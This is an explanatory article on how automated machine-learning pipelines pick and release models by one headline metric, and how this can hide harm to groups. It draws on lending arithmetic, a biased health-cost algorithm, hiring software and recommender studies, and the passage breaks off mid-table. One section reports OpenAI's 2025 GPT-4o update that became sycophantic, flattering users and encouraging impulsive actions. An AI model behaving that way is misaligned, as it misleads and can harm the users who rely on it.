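# Optimising a Single Metric in Automated Machine Learning Deployment, and the Risk to Fairness and Society

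## How an automated pipeline chooses and releases a model

A machine learning model is a program that makes predictions using a rule learned from past examples rather than written by a programmer. Lenders use such models to decide who receives credit, hospitals use them to rank patients by risk, and online platforms use them to choose what each user sees. Finding a good model takes much trial and error. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software does this search, choosing a learning algorithm, its settings and often the data processing for a given dataset. Other software puts the chosen model into service, monitors it and trains its replacement. Engineers call this later work machine learning operations (MLOps) and the whole sequence of steps a pipeline.

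Pipelines usually rank models by one score, the headline metric. It may be accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, or a commercial quantity such as engagement. A model can have the best score and still serve some groups of people worse than others. Following one model from data to service helps show where this can happen.

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. Its staff gather records of 5,000 past loans. Each record contains a label, "repaid" or "defaulted", and facts about the borrower, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job. A learning algorithm uses these records to produce a model that scores new applicants, and the lender approves those who score above a cut-off. People have already made consequential choices by this point. They chose to predict repayment rather than, say, the hardship a loan may cause. They also chose records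 that cover only people the lender had approved, since the applicants it rejected left no repayment history.

### Searching for the best-scoring model

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the labels. Before training, the software must choose an algorithm, such as logistic regression, decision trees or a neural network, and set its hyperparameters. These are settings that training does not change, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. To compare the options, the software withholds part of the data from training and counts each model's errors on that part. This step is called validation.

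Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, give the standard form of this search problem, which combines the choice of algorithm with the choice of its settings:

$$A^*, \lambda^* \in \arg\min_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

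Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of available algorithms, $A^{(j)}$ is one of them, and $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of settings it accepts. The software splits the data into a training part and a validation part in $k$ different ways. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ increases with the errors that a model trained on the training part makes on the validation part. The starred pair is the algorithm and settings with the lowest average loss over the $k$ splits.

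With $k = 5$, the software splits the lender's records into five blocks of 1,000. It tests each combination of algorithm and settings five times, each time training on four blocks and validating on the remaining one. If the metric is accuracy, the loss is the share of wrong predictions, and the software ranks a combination that averages 17.0% above one that averages 17.1%. Trying 200 combinations takes 1,000 training runs, and no one needs to inspect any of them.

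Tools differ mainly in how they pick the next combination to try. Auto-WEKA, an early AutoML system, uses Bayesian optimisation, which estimates statistically how loss depends on the settings and tries the most promising settings next. TPOT uses genetic programming, which varies and recombines the pipelines that have scored best so far. Weerts and colleagues point out that an AutoML system in its basic form takes a dataset and an evaluation metric from the user and returns a pipeline tuned to that metric. Deciding what problem to solve and judging the finished model against real-world aims are mostly outside its scope. Some systems also accept a fairness measure as a second objective or as a limit, but somebody has to supply it.

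### Promotion rules

The winning model goes into a model registry, a catalogue that stores each trained version with its scores and its origin. It is now a candidate, and the pipeline needs a promotion rule to settle whether it replaces the current model. McClendon, Venkatesh and Morinelli (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment*, describe the crudest option, which is to release every newly trained model automatically. The simplest rule that makes any comparison is "replace if the new validation score is higher":

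$$s_{t+1} > s_t \;\Rightarrow\; M_{t+1} \text{ replaces } M_t$$

where $M_t$ is the current model, $M_{t+1}$ is the candidate, and $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are their validation scores.

The rule has two weaknesses even if accuracy is the only goal. In McClendon and colleagues' version, $s_t$ is a score on file from the previous training round, which used an older validation set. A candidate may therefore win because recent borrowers happened to be easier to predict. The rule also has no margin for chance, so it promotes a candidate that leads by only 0.1 percentage points, or one borrower in 1,000. That lead is no evidence of a better model, because if a model is right about 83% of the time, its measured accuracy on 1,000 borrowers has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points.

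A few lines of code can carry out such a promotion. In one public project that Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues (2026) examined in *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?*, a script in the release workflow moves a model version to the registry's "Production" stage.

### Testing on live cases

Validation uses old records, and a more careful lender will also want results from current applicants. An A/B test provides them. In its usual form, the lender assigns incoming applicants at random to the current model or to the candidate, waits for a number of cases that it fixed in advance, and promotes the candidate only if its results are better by more than chance would explain. McClendon and colleagues use a variant in which both models score the same new cases, and they give the required number as

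$$n = \left(\frac{(Z_{1-\alpha} + Z_{1-\beta})\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of promoting a model that is no better, $1-\beta$ is the chance of detecting a real improvement, $\sigma$ is the variability of the metric, $\delta$ is the smallest improvement worth having, and the $Z$ terms are the matching values from the normal distribution. For a model with 83% accuracy, an improvement of one percentage point, a 5% risk and an 80% chance of detection, the formula gives about 8,700 loans. A lender that issues 500 loans a month would need almost a year and a half to collect them, before counting the time that borrowers take to repay or default. Some pipelines replace the fixed test with a bandit algorithm, which shifts cases towards the better-scoring model as results come in.

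A canary release is meant to catch a bad model before it does much damage. The pipeline sends a small share of applications, perhaps 5%, to the candidate while the current model handles the rest, and monitoring software compares the two. If the candidate does at least as well, its share grows in steps until it handles everything. If it does worse, the pipeline returns all traffic to the previous model, which is called a rollback. Amou Najafabadi, Haug and colleagues (2026), in *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment*, reviewed 103 practitioner web sources and found that teams typically begin with shadow deployment, then move to canary releases and later to A/B tests. In shadow deployment, the candidate scores live cases but nobody acts on its output.

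These checks take time and reduce accuracy, so optimising a single score can favour removing them. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a release system in which every retrained model must pass a two-stage canary. The paper tests the system on 13 data streams and scores it by the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for one retraining was no larger than the loss from one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the possibility of rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. A team that tuned its release process by that score alone would remove the safeguard. Canaries may still be valuable, because the score does not measure who bears the errors while a bad model is live.

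### Monitoring, retraining and rollback

Once the loan model is in service, conditions change. Interest rates rise, employers close, and the link between an applicant's details and repayment shifts, which engineers call concept drift. To detect such changes, monitoring software can immediately compare the features of this week's applicants with those in the training data, but it can measure accuracy only after the labels arrive. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, found that outcome labels in production are often late, costly or unavailable. Acting on a prediction can also make it impossible to check. In the review's clinical example, a high-risk prediction prompts treatment and the treatment prevents the event, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a lender that refuses an applicant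 doesn't learn whether that person would have repaid.

According to *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), teams often start retraining on a fixed schedule or when a drift measure crosses a set threshold. Neither trigger depends on why the data changed. For example, if a software update switches the income field from yearly to monthly figures, predictions worsen, the drift alarm goes off, and the pipeline trains a new model on the faulty records. Sadeghian and colleagues treat this case as the main reason to have a rollback. They also argue for keeping the current model and alerting a person when labels are too scarce or unreliable for safe retraining.

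After retraining, the cycle begins again at the promotion rule.

### Why pipelines use one number

The search formula and the promotion rule both depend on being able to rank any two models, which a single metric makes possible. Two metrics often give conflicting rankings. If one model is more accurate and another treats groups more equally, somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for more equal treatment. With one metric, the team either discussed that trade-off before the search or never did, and the software can work through thousands of candidates without consulting anyone. A rule fixed in advance also has the benefit of consistency, because it stops an engineer from promoting a favourite. The practitioners whom Amou Najafabadi and colleagues reviewed recommend automation partly because it reduces manual errors and makes results reproducible.

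Validation accuracy is also quick to obtain. The labels are already in the dataset, so the pipeline can calculate it as soon as training ends. The lender, its customers and its regulator may care more about other effects, such as whether the loans left borrowers better off, but these take years to appear and may never reach the lender's records. Validation accuracy is thus a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about.

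Developers' logging habits reinforce the preference. Nirujan and colleagues cite an analysis by Foalem and colleagues of 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Even in these projects, developers mostly logged training metrics and system performance, and rarely logged fairness measures or results for subgroups.

### How far release is automated in practice

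Full automation still appears to be uncommon. In the 2025–2026 edition of DataTalks.Club's *Machine Learning & MLOps*, a survey of a practitioner community, 48% of respondents did not retrain their production models. Another 28% retrained when performance dropped, 20% on a schedule and 4% continuously. Only 7% described their operations as advanced, a category that included automated retraining. These figures are rough, and one question in the survey drew just 12 respondents, but other evidence also suggests that full automation is uncommon. Zampetti and colleagues found that only 24 of 969 open-source projects ran an MLOps framework inside their automated release workflow. *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna, 2025) describes retraining and redeployment as steps that people still often trigger by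 hand.

Tools for automated release are more widespread than automated retraining. In the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning's survey, *The State of Production ML in 2025* (2025), 84% of the practitioners who answered the question had continuous integration and deployment, software that builds, tests and ships each change. Far fewer could test a model on live cases, with 49% reporting A/B tests for models and 31% reporting canary releases. The survey had 135 responses, but as few as 64 people answered some questions. *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) found that even fewer practitioners, about 13%, monitored for fairness, but its survey dates from early 2022.

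Counting teams probably understates how many decisions automated pipelines make, because it doesn't show how often a few large firms retrain their models. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3,000 pipelines at Google that had trained over 450,000 models in a little more than four months. The average pipeline updated its models seven times a day, and 1.12% of pipelines did so more than 100 times a day. Only about one retraining in four led to a release. Reasons for the others stopping could include a score no better than the current model's, a failed validation check or a limit on how often the system accepts new models. When pipelines retrain this often, people can write the checks but can hardly review each result.

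Professional advice also favours automation. Among the 103 sources that Amou Najafabadi and colleagues reviewed, 53 recommended mature automated release pipelines and nine recommended automatic rollback, while six recommended that a person approve each model before it goes live. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) treats manual repetition of the lifecycle as a gap and prescribes automating it fully. Automated fairness checks are much less developed. Nirujan and colleagues found several designs that block a model if it fails a fairness or documentation requirement, but much of the work they reviewed was proposals and prototypes, with fewer tests in production.

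### Measuring a difference between groups

A fairness check needs its own metric. Two common ones compare sensitive groups, which are groups of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, for which unequal outcomes raise legal or ethical concerns. Both metrics are based on the positive prediction, which in this case is "will repay" and leads to approval.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people who receive the positive prediction. The equalised odds gap also takes the true outcome into account. It uses the true positive rate, which is the share approved among people who do repay, and the false positive rate, which is the share approved among people who default. The gap is the larger of the two differences between groups. With $R$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the true outcome and $A$ for the group:

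$$\text{demographic parity gap} = \left|P(R{=}1 \mid A{=}a) - P(R{=}1 \mid A{=}b)\right|$$

$$\text{equalised odds gap} = \max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left|P(R{=}1 \mid Y{=}y, A{=}a) - P(R{=}1 \mid Y{=}y, A{=}b)\right|$$

Suppose that one validation block of 1,000 past borrowers gives these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 800 | 200 |
| Repaid | 600 | 100 |
| Repaid, and the model approves | 540 | 70 |
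| Defaulted | 200 | 100 |
| Defaulted, and the model approves | 60 | 20 |

The model approves 600 of 800 people in group A, or 75%, and 90 of 200 in group B, or 45%. The demographic parity gap is 30 percentage points. Among people who repaid, the model approves 540 of 600 in group A (90%) and 70 of 100 in group B (70%), a difference of 20 points. Among those who defaulted, it approves 60 of 200 in group A (30%) and 20 of 100 in group B (20%), a difference of 10 points. The equalised odds gap is the larger of these two differences, 20 points.

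The two measures can disagree. In this block, 75% of group A and 50% of group B repaid, so a model that predicted every case correctly would have an equalised odds gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 25 points. More generally, Weerts and colleagues state that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor where the true rates differ between groups. Which measure suits a given use depends on law and ethics as well as statistics.

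Accuracy on the same table is 83%, since the model classifies 680 people in group A and 150 in group B correctly. In a pipeline without a human gate, accuracy determines which algorithm and settings the lender uses and whether a candidate replaces the current model, and therefore which applicants near the cut-off gain or lose a loan. When the same metric drives monitoring, it also determines when retraining starts, whether a canary release expands and whether an old model returns. Under accuracy, refusing someone who would have repaid counts as much as lending to someone who defaults, and an error counts the same in either group. A candidate that approved 11 more of the repaying borrowers in group A and refused 10 more of those in group B would score 83.1% and replace the current model, even though the equalised odds gap would rise from 20 points to about 32.

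## What a single headline metric can hide

In the lender's example, a candidate model won by one borrower in 1,000 while treating the two groups less equally. A larger winning margin can hide a larger loss of fairness. A headline metric can hide other problems too. It may measure the wrong outcome, or users may approve of something that is bad for them. Because the metric scores each decision separately, it can also miss harms that appear only across many decisions.

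### Averaging over groups of unequal size

Overall accuracy is the average of each group's accuracy, weighted by the group's share of the population. Suppose that 90% of people are in group A and 10% are in group B. The current model is 90% accurate for both groups. The candidate is 93% accurate for A but only 75% accurate for B, so its overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.93 + 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.912$$

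A rule that promotes the higher score releases the candidate, because 91.2% beats 90%. Meanwhile, group B's error rate rises from 10% to 25%. For 10,000 people, the numbers of errors are:

| | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (9,000 people) | 900 | 630 |
| Group B (1,000 people) | 100 | 250 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 880 |

The candidate makes 270 fewer errors in group A and 150 more in group B. Its overall improvement is real, so a longer A/B test would only confirm it.

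The sizes of the groups determine how much harm a gain can hide. Here, a gain of one percentage point for A cancels a loss of nine points for B, and the candidate would have won as long as its accuracy for B was above 63%. If group B were only 1% of the population, a one-point gain for A would cancel a loss of 99 points for B.

Training can easily produce such a model. Suppose that job tenure predicts repayment well in group A but poorly in group B, where many people do seasonal work. Because most borrowers are in group A, a model that relies heavily on job tenure may make fewer errors overall while refusing reliable seasonal workers. Many models often score almost equally well (model multiplicity), so the lender might not have to give up accuracy to treat these workers better. But a search that ranks models only by accuracy does not favour those that perform more equally across groups. Weerts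 and colleagues cite facial recognition systems that fail disproportionately for darker-skinned women as a well-known case of unequal performance.

Averaging can also weaken a fairness check. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million job applications that the hiring software company pymetrics scored between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position compared their play with that of the employer's current staff. The model then marked each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". Employers rarely considered applicants marked "do not recommend".

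US regulators compare the share of each racial group that passes a selection step with the share of the most successful group. If the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant, the step has an "adverse impact", which can prompt an investigation. Across all applications, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions that had enough data. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the overall ratio was also above 0.8, but 5.3% of positions had an adverse impact.

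The overall figures looked acceptable because positions with large disparities were averaged with positions that had small or opposite ones. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still recommend equal shares of men and women in total. If Black and Asian applicants to the positions with an adverse impact had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed.

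These results are strong evidence of unequal selection, since they come from real decisions and account for the number of positions tested. They do not establish that any employer broke the law, because a disparity is only the start of a legal inquiry. Most applicants did not state their race, and the analysis leaves out positions where fewer than 30 did, so Bommasani and colleagues think the analysis understates the total adverse impact. The disparities arose even though pymetrics aimed to remove bias from each model it built.

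### Predicting the wrong outcome

Separate accuracy figures for each group would reveal the loss in the 90/10 example, but they can still look good if the model predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for care management programmes. These programmes offer people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted their medical costs instead.

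Cost seemed a reasonable thing to predict. Sicker patients usually need and receive more care, insurers already record what they pay for it, and the programmes partly aimed to save money. Predicting cost was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it measured how accurately they predicted cost. A developer that switched to predicting illness might well have ranked lower in that evaluation.

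Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015, and linked them to medical records and insurance claims. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and its scores corresponded to similar costs for both groups. Among patients with the median score, for example, costs in the following year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Comparing predicted with actual costs by race would have revealed little wrong.

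The comparison was very different with illness as the outcome. The health system automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores reached the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

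The explanation is that Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute such gaps to unequal access to care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat patients. Because of this gap, when a Black patient and a White patient had the same expected cost, the Black patient was sicker on average. A more accurate cost prediction would not have removed this difference, because it was present in the costs themselves.

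To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each predicted. The table compares the patients in the top 3% of each model's risk scores.

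| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A pipeline would choose the first of these models if it ranked them by how well they found expensive patients, and the third if it ranked them by how well they found chronic illness. These two models would select very different patients. Choosing which outcome to predict is outside the scope of an AutoML search.

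Human review corrected little of the problem. Doctors received extra information about patients above the 55th percentile and could consider them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment at the same rate within each band of risk scores would have produced 18.3%, while choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions in each band would have produced 26.9%.

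Changing the target worked better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same risk scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used existing data, so it does not show how much patients' health would improve.

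Detecting such a mistake may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity that compares possible outcomes for signs of bias. In a test on a version of the same problem, it identified the least biased of the three outcomes using data from 1,024 patients. The method still depends on the data including a better outcome.

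### Releasing a model because users like it

User approval, like cost, can be a risky target, even though it comes directly from the people a product serves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, partly because users in a test liked it, but withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI wrote that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

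In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, described how the company had trained and tested the update.

OpenAI refines its chat models partly through reinforcement learning, which makes responses that score well on several reward signals more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Other changes involved memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

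An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the replies and their scores on each signal are the same.

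Before release, OpenAI ran several kinds of test:

- Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on topics such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness, generally looked good.
- A/B tests with a small share of users also looked good. These used measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
- Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, were less satisfied. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy.

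OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no test for it. The measurements were favourable, but the testers had doubts. OpenAI released the update because users in the test had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days' exposure could affect many people.

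Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It also committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is a tester's judgement. It planned an optional early test phase for users and fuller notes about each update. The two accounts came too early to show whether these measures worked.

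Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither includes the weights of the reward signals or the results of the A/B test, so the exact cause remains uncertain. The account of the release decision is more convincing, since the company had little to gain from admitting that it had overruled its testers. User approval was both a training signal and a measure in the live test. When people prefer flattery, training on their approval can make a model more flattering, and the change can then look like an improvement in a test that measures approval.

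A/B tests also tend to report averages, which can hide losses for some groups of users, and short tests can miss how a system later learns from its users' behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) found that celebrity videos urging people to go to sleep raised late-night use of a video platform by 14.75%, and that overall use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

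### A narrower range for each user

Recommendation systems choose which songs, films or news stories a person sees first. Companies often judge these systems by clicks, streams or viewing time, none of which measures variety. A listener who plays ten programmes about crime adds as many streams as one who plays ten programmes on different subjects.

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, tested the effect on variety in an experiment at Spotify. The experiment covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, each user saw a shelf of ten suggested podcasts. One group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age band and country. For the other group, a neural network chose podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. Both sets of suggestions were meant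 only to increase podcast listening.

By that measure, personalisation was a clear success, increasing podcast streams per user by 28.9%. To measure variety, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{c} s_c \ln s_c$$

where $s_c$ is the share of a person's streams in category $c$, such as comedy or true crime. Entropy is zero for someone who listens to one category and about 0.69 for someone who divides their time equally between two. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. At the same time, differences between listeners' choices increased by 6.0%. Each person heard a narrower range, while listeners as a whole became less alike.

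The 11.5% figure may reflect a change in who listened as well as personalisation's effect on each listener. Personalisation persuaded more people to try a podcast, so the listeners in the two groups were not fully comparable, and newcomers who tried only one or two podcasts could have lowered the average. Holtz and colleagues therefore used a statistical method to estimate the effect on people who would have listened either way. Among these people, entropy fell by 0.07, about a tenth of the difference between listening to one category and dividing time equally between two. That supports a real but modest narrowing. The experiment was short and its suggestions did not change in response to what people played, so it can't show whether the effect would grow over time.

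However, improving a recommender can also make viewing less concentrated. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report an experiment with about 8.6 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. For 60 days, one group kept an older version of the recommender, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements increased viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles each person played by 1.2%. They also moved viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly towards moderately popular ones. A standard index of concentration, which falls as viewing spreads over more titles, fell by 1.2%.

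All the researchers worked at Netflix, but the random assignment and the size of the experiment make the result hard to dismiss. An earlier analysis, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), also found that Netflix's recommender combined high engagement with high diversity. It estimated that random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and hardly increase diversity.

The Spotify and Netflix results are compatible, partly because the companies measured different things. Netflix counted titles, and a person can watch more titles without watching more kinds of title. Spotify measured categories for each listener. It also found that listeners became less alike, which is similar to Netflix viewing spreading beyond the biggest hits. The companies also made different comparisons. Spotify tested personalised suggestions against popular ones, while Netflix tested a personalised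 system against an improved version of the same system.

Variety for each person and variety across a platform can move in opposite directions. In an example from Holtz and colleagues, four users each consume one different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all four to consume A and B, so each person's variety rises from one item to two while the group's falls from four to two. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the wider evidence as often conflicting. That evidence shows that engagement can rise while variety falls, but it does not support a general claim that optimising engagement narrows what people consume. A company that cares about variety therefore has to measure it separately. The harm from a narrower range also depends on the content. Fewer podcast categories may matter little, while a narrower range of political news could matter more, but the Spotify experiment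 did not test news or political views separately.

### When many organisations reject the same people

A model's effect on a person can also depend on which models other organisations use. Suppose three lenders each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, 6.4% of people who apply to all three receive no loan, since $0.4^3 = 0.064$. If all three use the same model and cut-off, 40% receive none. Each lender's accuracy and rejection rate could be the same in both cases, so no lender would see the difference in those metrics.

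When many decision-makers use the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which particular people or groups receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Its experiments on standard fairness datasets found that models trained on the same data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes, and that the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for models adapted from a shared general-purpose model. Organisations whose automated pipelines use similar data, tools and metrics could arrive at similar models without buying them from the same company, though it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

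In the pymetrics data, which come from real decisions, the software did not recommend 41.8% of applications on average. If four positions each rejected applicants independently at that rate, about 3% of people would be rejected for all four. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of applicants to four positions were rejected for all four, and 4% of applicants to ten positions were rejected for all ten. The observed rate was also significantly higher than their own baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate, at every number of applications.

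Part of the reason is that different employers sometimes used the same model, although few applicants were assessed by the same one twice. More often, separate models gave similar weight to the same stored game results. Applicants could take the tests only once every 330 days, so one poor performance could affect many applications.

The researchers also simulated what would happen if people applied more widely. They ran 939 applicants through 495 models and found that every applicant would have passed at least 52. However, when the simulation limited people to positions connected with their actual applications, they needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

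It is harder to establish how much of this pattern comes from the monoculture. Accurate models would also agree if some applicants were weaker candidates for most jobs, and the researchers had no separate measure of applicants' ability. They compared the results with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections closely matched the pattern expected from independent decisions. But those applications were similarly appealing by design, which removed much of the variation in quality that could make employers agree. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of shared software from that of real differences between applicants.

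Agreement between models can also lead to worse decisions overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that this can happen even when the shared algorithm is more accurate for any one organisation on its own. When employers judge applicants separately, one may recognise a good candidate whom another has underrated, but if they all use the same ranking, they repeat its mistakes.

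Raghavan has since argued that other objections to monoculture are weaker than they seem. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm does not change how many people end up without one, because once the first employer has hired its top-ranked candidate, the next can hire the runner-up. In their example, three equally placed candidates compete for two jobs, and each has a one-in-three chance of being left out whether the employers share a random ranking or use separate ones.

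This argument is sound when the number of places is fixed, but it applies less well to loans. A lender can approve everyone above its cut-off, so separate models may let more people get credit from at least one lender. Even in hiring, a shared model may repeatedly exclude the same people if employers use it for years, although Hedden and Raghavan note that companies often change their algorithms. They accept that using different models can bring in more information and give unfamiliar candidates more chances. Combining the models into one could preserve much of that benefit, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

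### When a single metric works well

A single metric makes promotion decisions consistent, and it is also transparent, because anyone with the data can recalculate it. A clear target can make harm easier to find, too. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the health algorithm's bias because they knew the algorithm predicted cost, and the manufacturer could reduce the bias by changing that target while keeping the rest of its method. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct in a monoculture, with one shared algorithm, than in the combined effects of many algorithms.

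Human judgement is harder to check than a metric and is not always better. Doctors corrected only a small part of the health algorithm's bias. OpenAI's testers were right to have doubts about GPT-4o, but one case is little evidence of how often such doubts are right, and companies have less reason to publicise doubts that proved unfounded.

Higher accuracy can also help every group. If the lender's records contain faulty incomes for all kinds of borrower, correcting them should improve predictions for everyone. In the 90/10 example, a candidate with 92% accuracy for A and 91% for B would score 91.9% overall, beating both the current model and the harmful candidate. Choosing by accuracy alone would then have given the right result. This works when three conditions hold:

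- The improvement comes from information or methods that help in every group.
- The label measures the outcome equally well in every group, as cost did not in the health example.
- Better predictions for one group do not take a limited resource from another. In a care programme with a fixed number of places, a fairer selection necessarily means fewer places for some patients.

The overall score can guarantee good results for a small group only when it is very high. If $e$ is the overall error rate and $w_B$ is group B's share of the population, then B's error rate can be no higher than

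$$e_B \leq \frac{e}{w_B}$$

For a given overall error rate, group B's error rate is highest when every error falls on group B. If a group makes up 10% of the population, an overall error rate of 1% means that the group's error rate is at most 10%. The winning candidate in the 90/10 example has an overall error rate of 8.8%, so judging from that figure alone, B's error rate could be as high as 88%. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a model with 99% overall accuracy could be wrong about every member of the group.

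In the Netflix experiment, optimising a narrow target brought wider benefits. The company optimised signs of engagement, such as plays and ratings, and viewing became less concentrated even though none of the changes aimed to promote less popular titles. Aridor and colleagues explain that the recommender became better at learning from limited data, so it depended less on suggesting hits. The benefit hardly reached the least popular half of titles, probably because they had too few viewers for the system to learn who would like them. Small groups of people can face the same problem when a model has few examples to learn from.

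## Choosing groups, fairness measures and limits

Before an AutoML system can search for a model that respects a fairness limit, people must decide whom the model could harm, which groups to compare, which errors matter most, how to measure unfairness and how much of it to accept. These choices can change which model the system selects, and they cannot be determined from the data.

### Whom the model could harm

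A lender might start with the characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as race, sex, age and disability, then ask who else its model could fail. For example, a model based on job tenure might refuse seasonal workers, who are not usually a protected group. Weerts and colleagues warn that teams often cannot predict which subgroups a system will fail, so they tend to react after the harm appears. Race and gender are also social categories that are hard to record. For instance, a form with four ethnic categories hides any differences within each one.

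Checking one characteristic at a time can miss people who are at a disadvantage because of two together. Suppose that each of the four groups below contains 100 borrowers who would repay, and the model approves these numbers:

| | Men | Women | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 70 | 80% |
| Group B | 70 | 90 | 80% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | |

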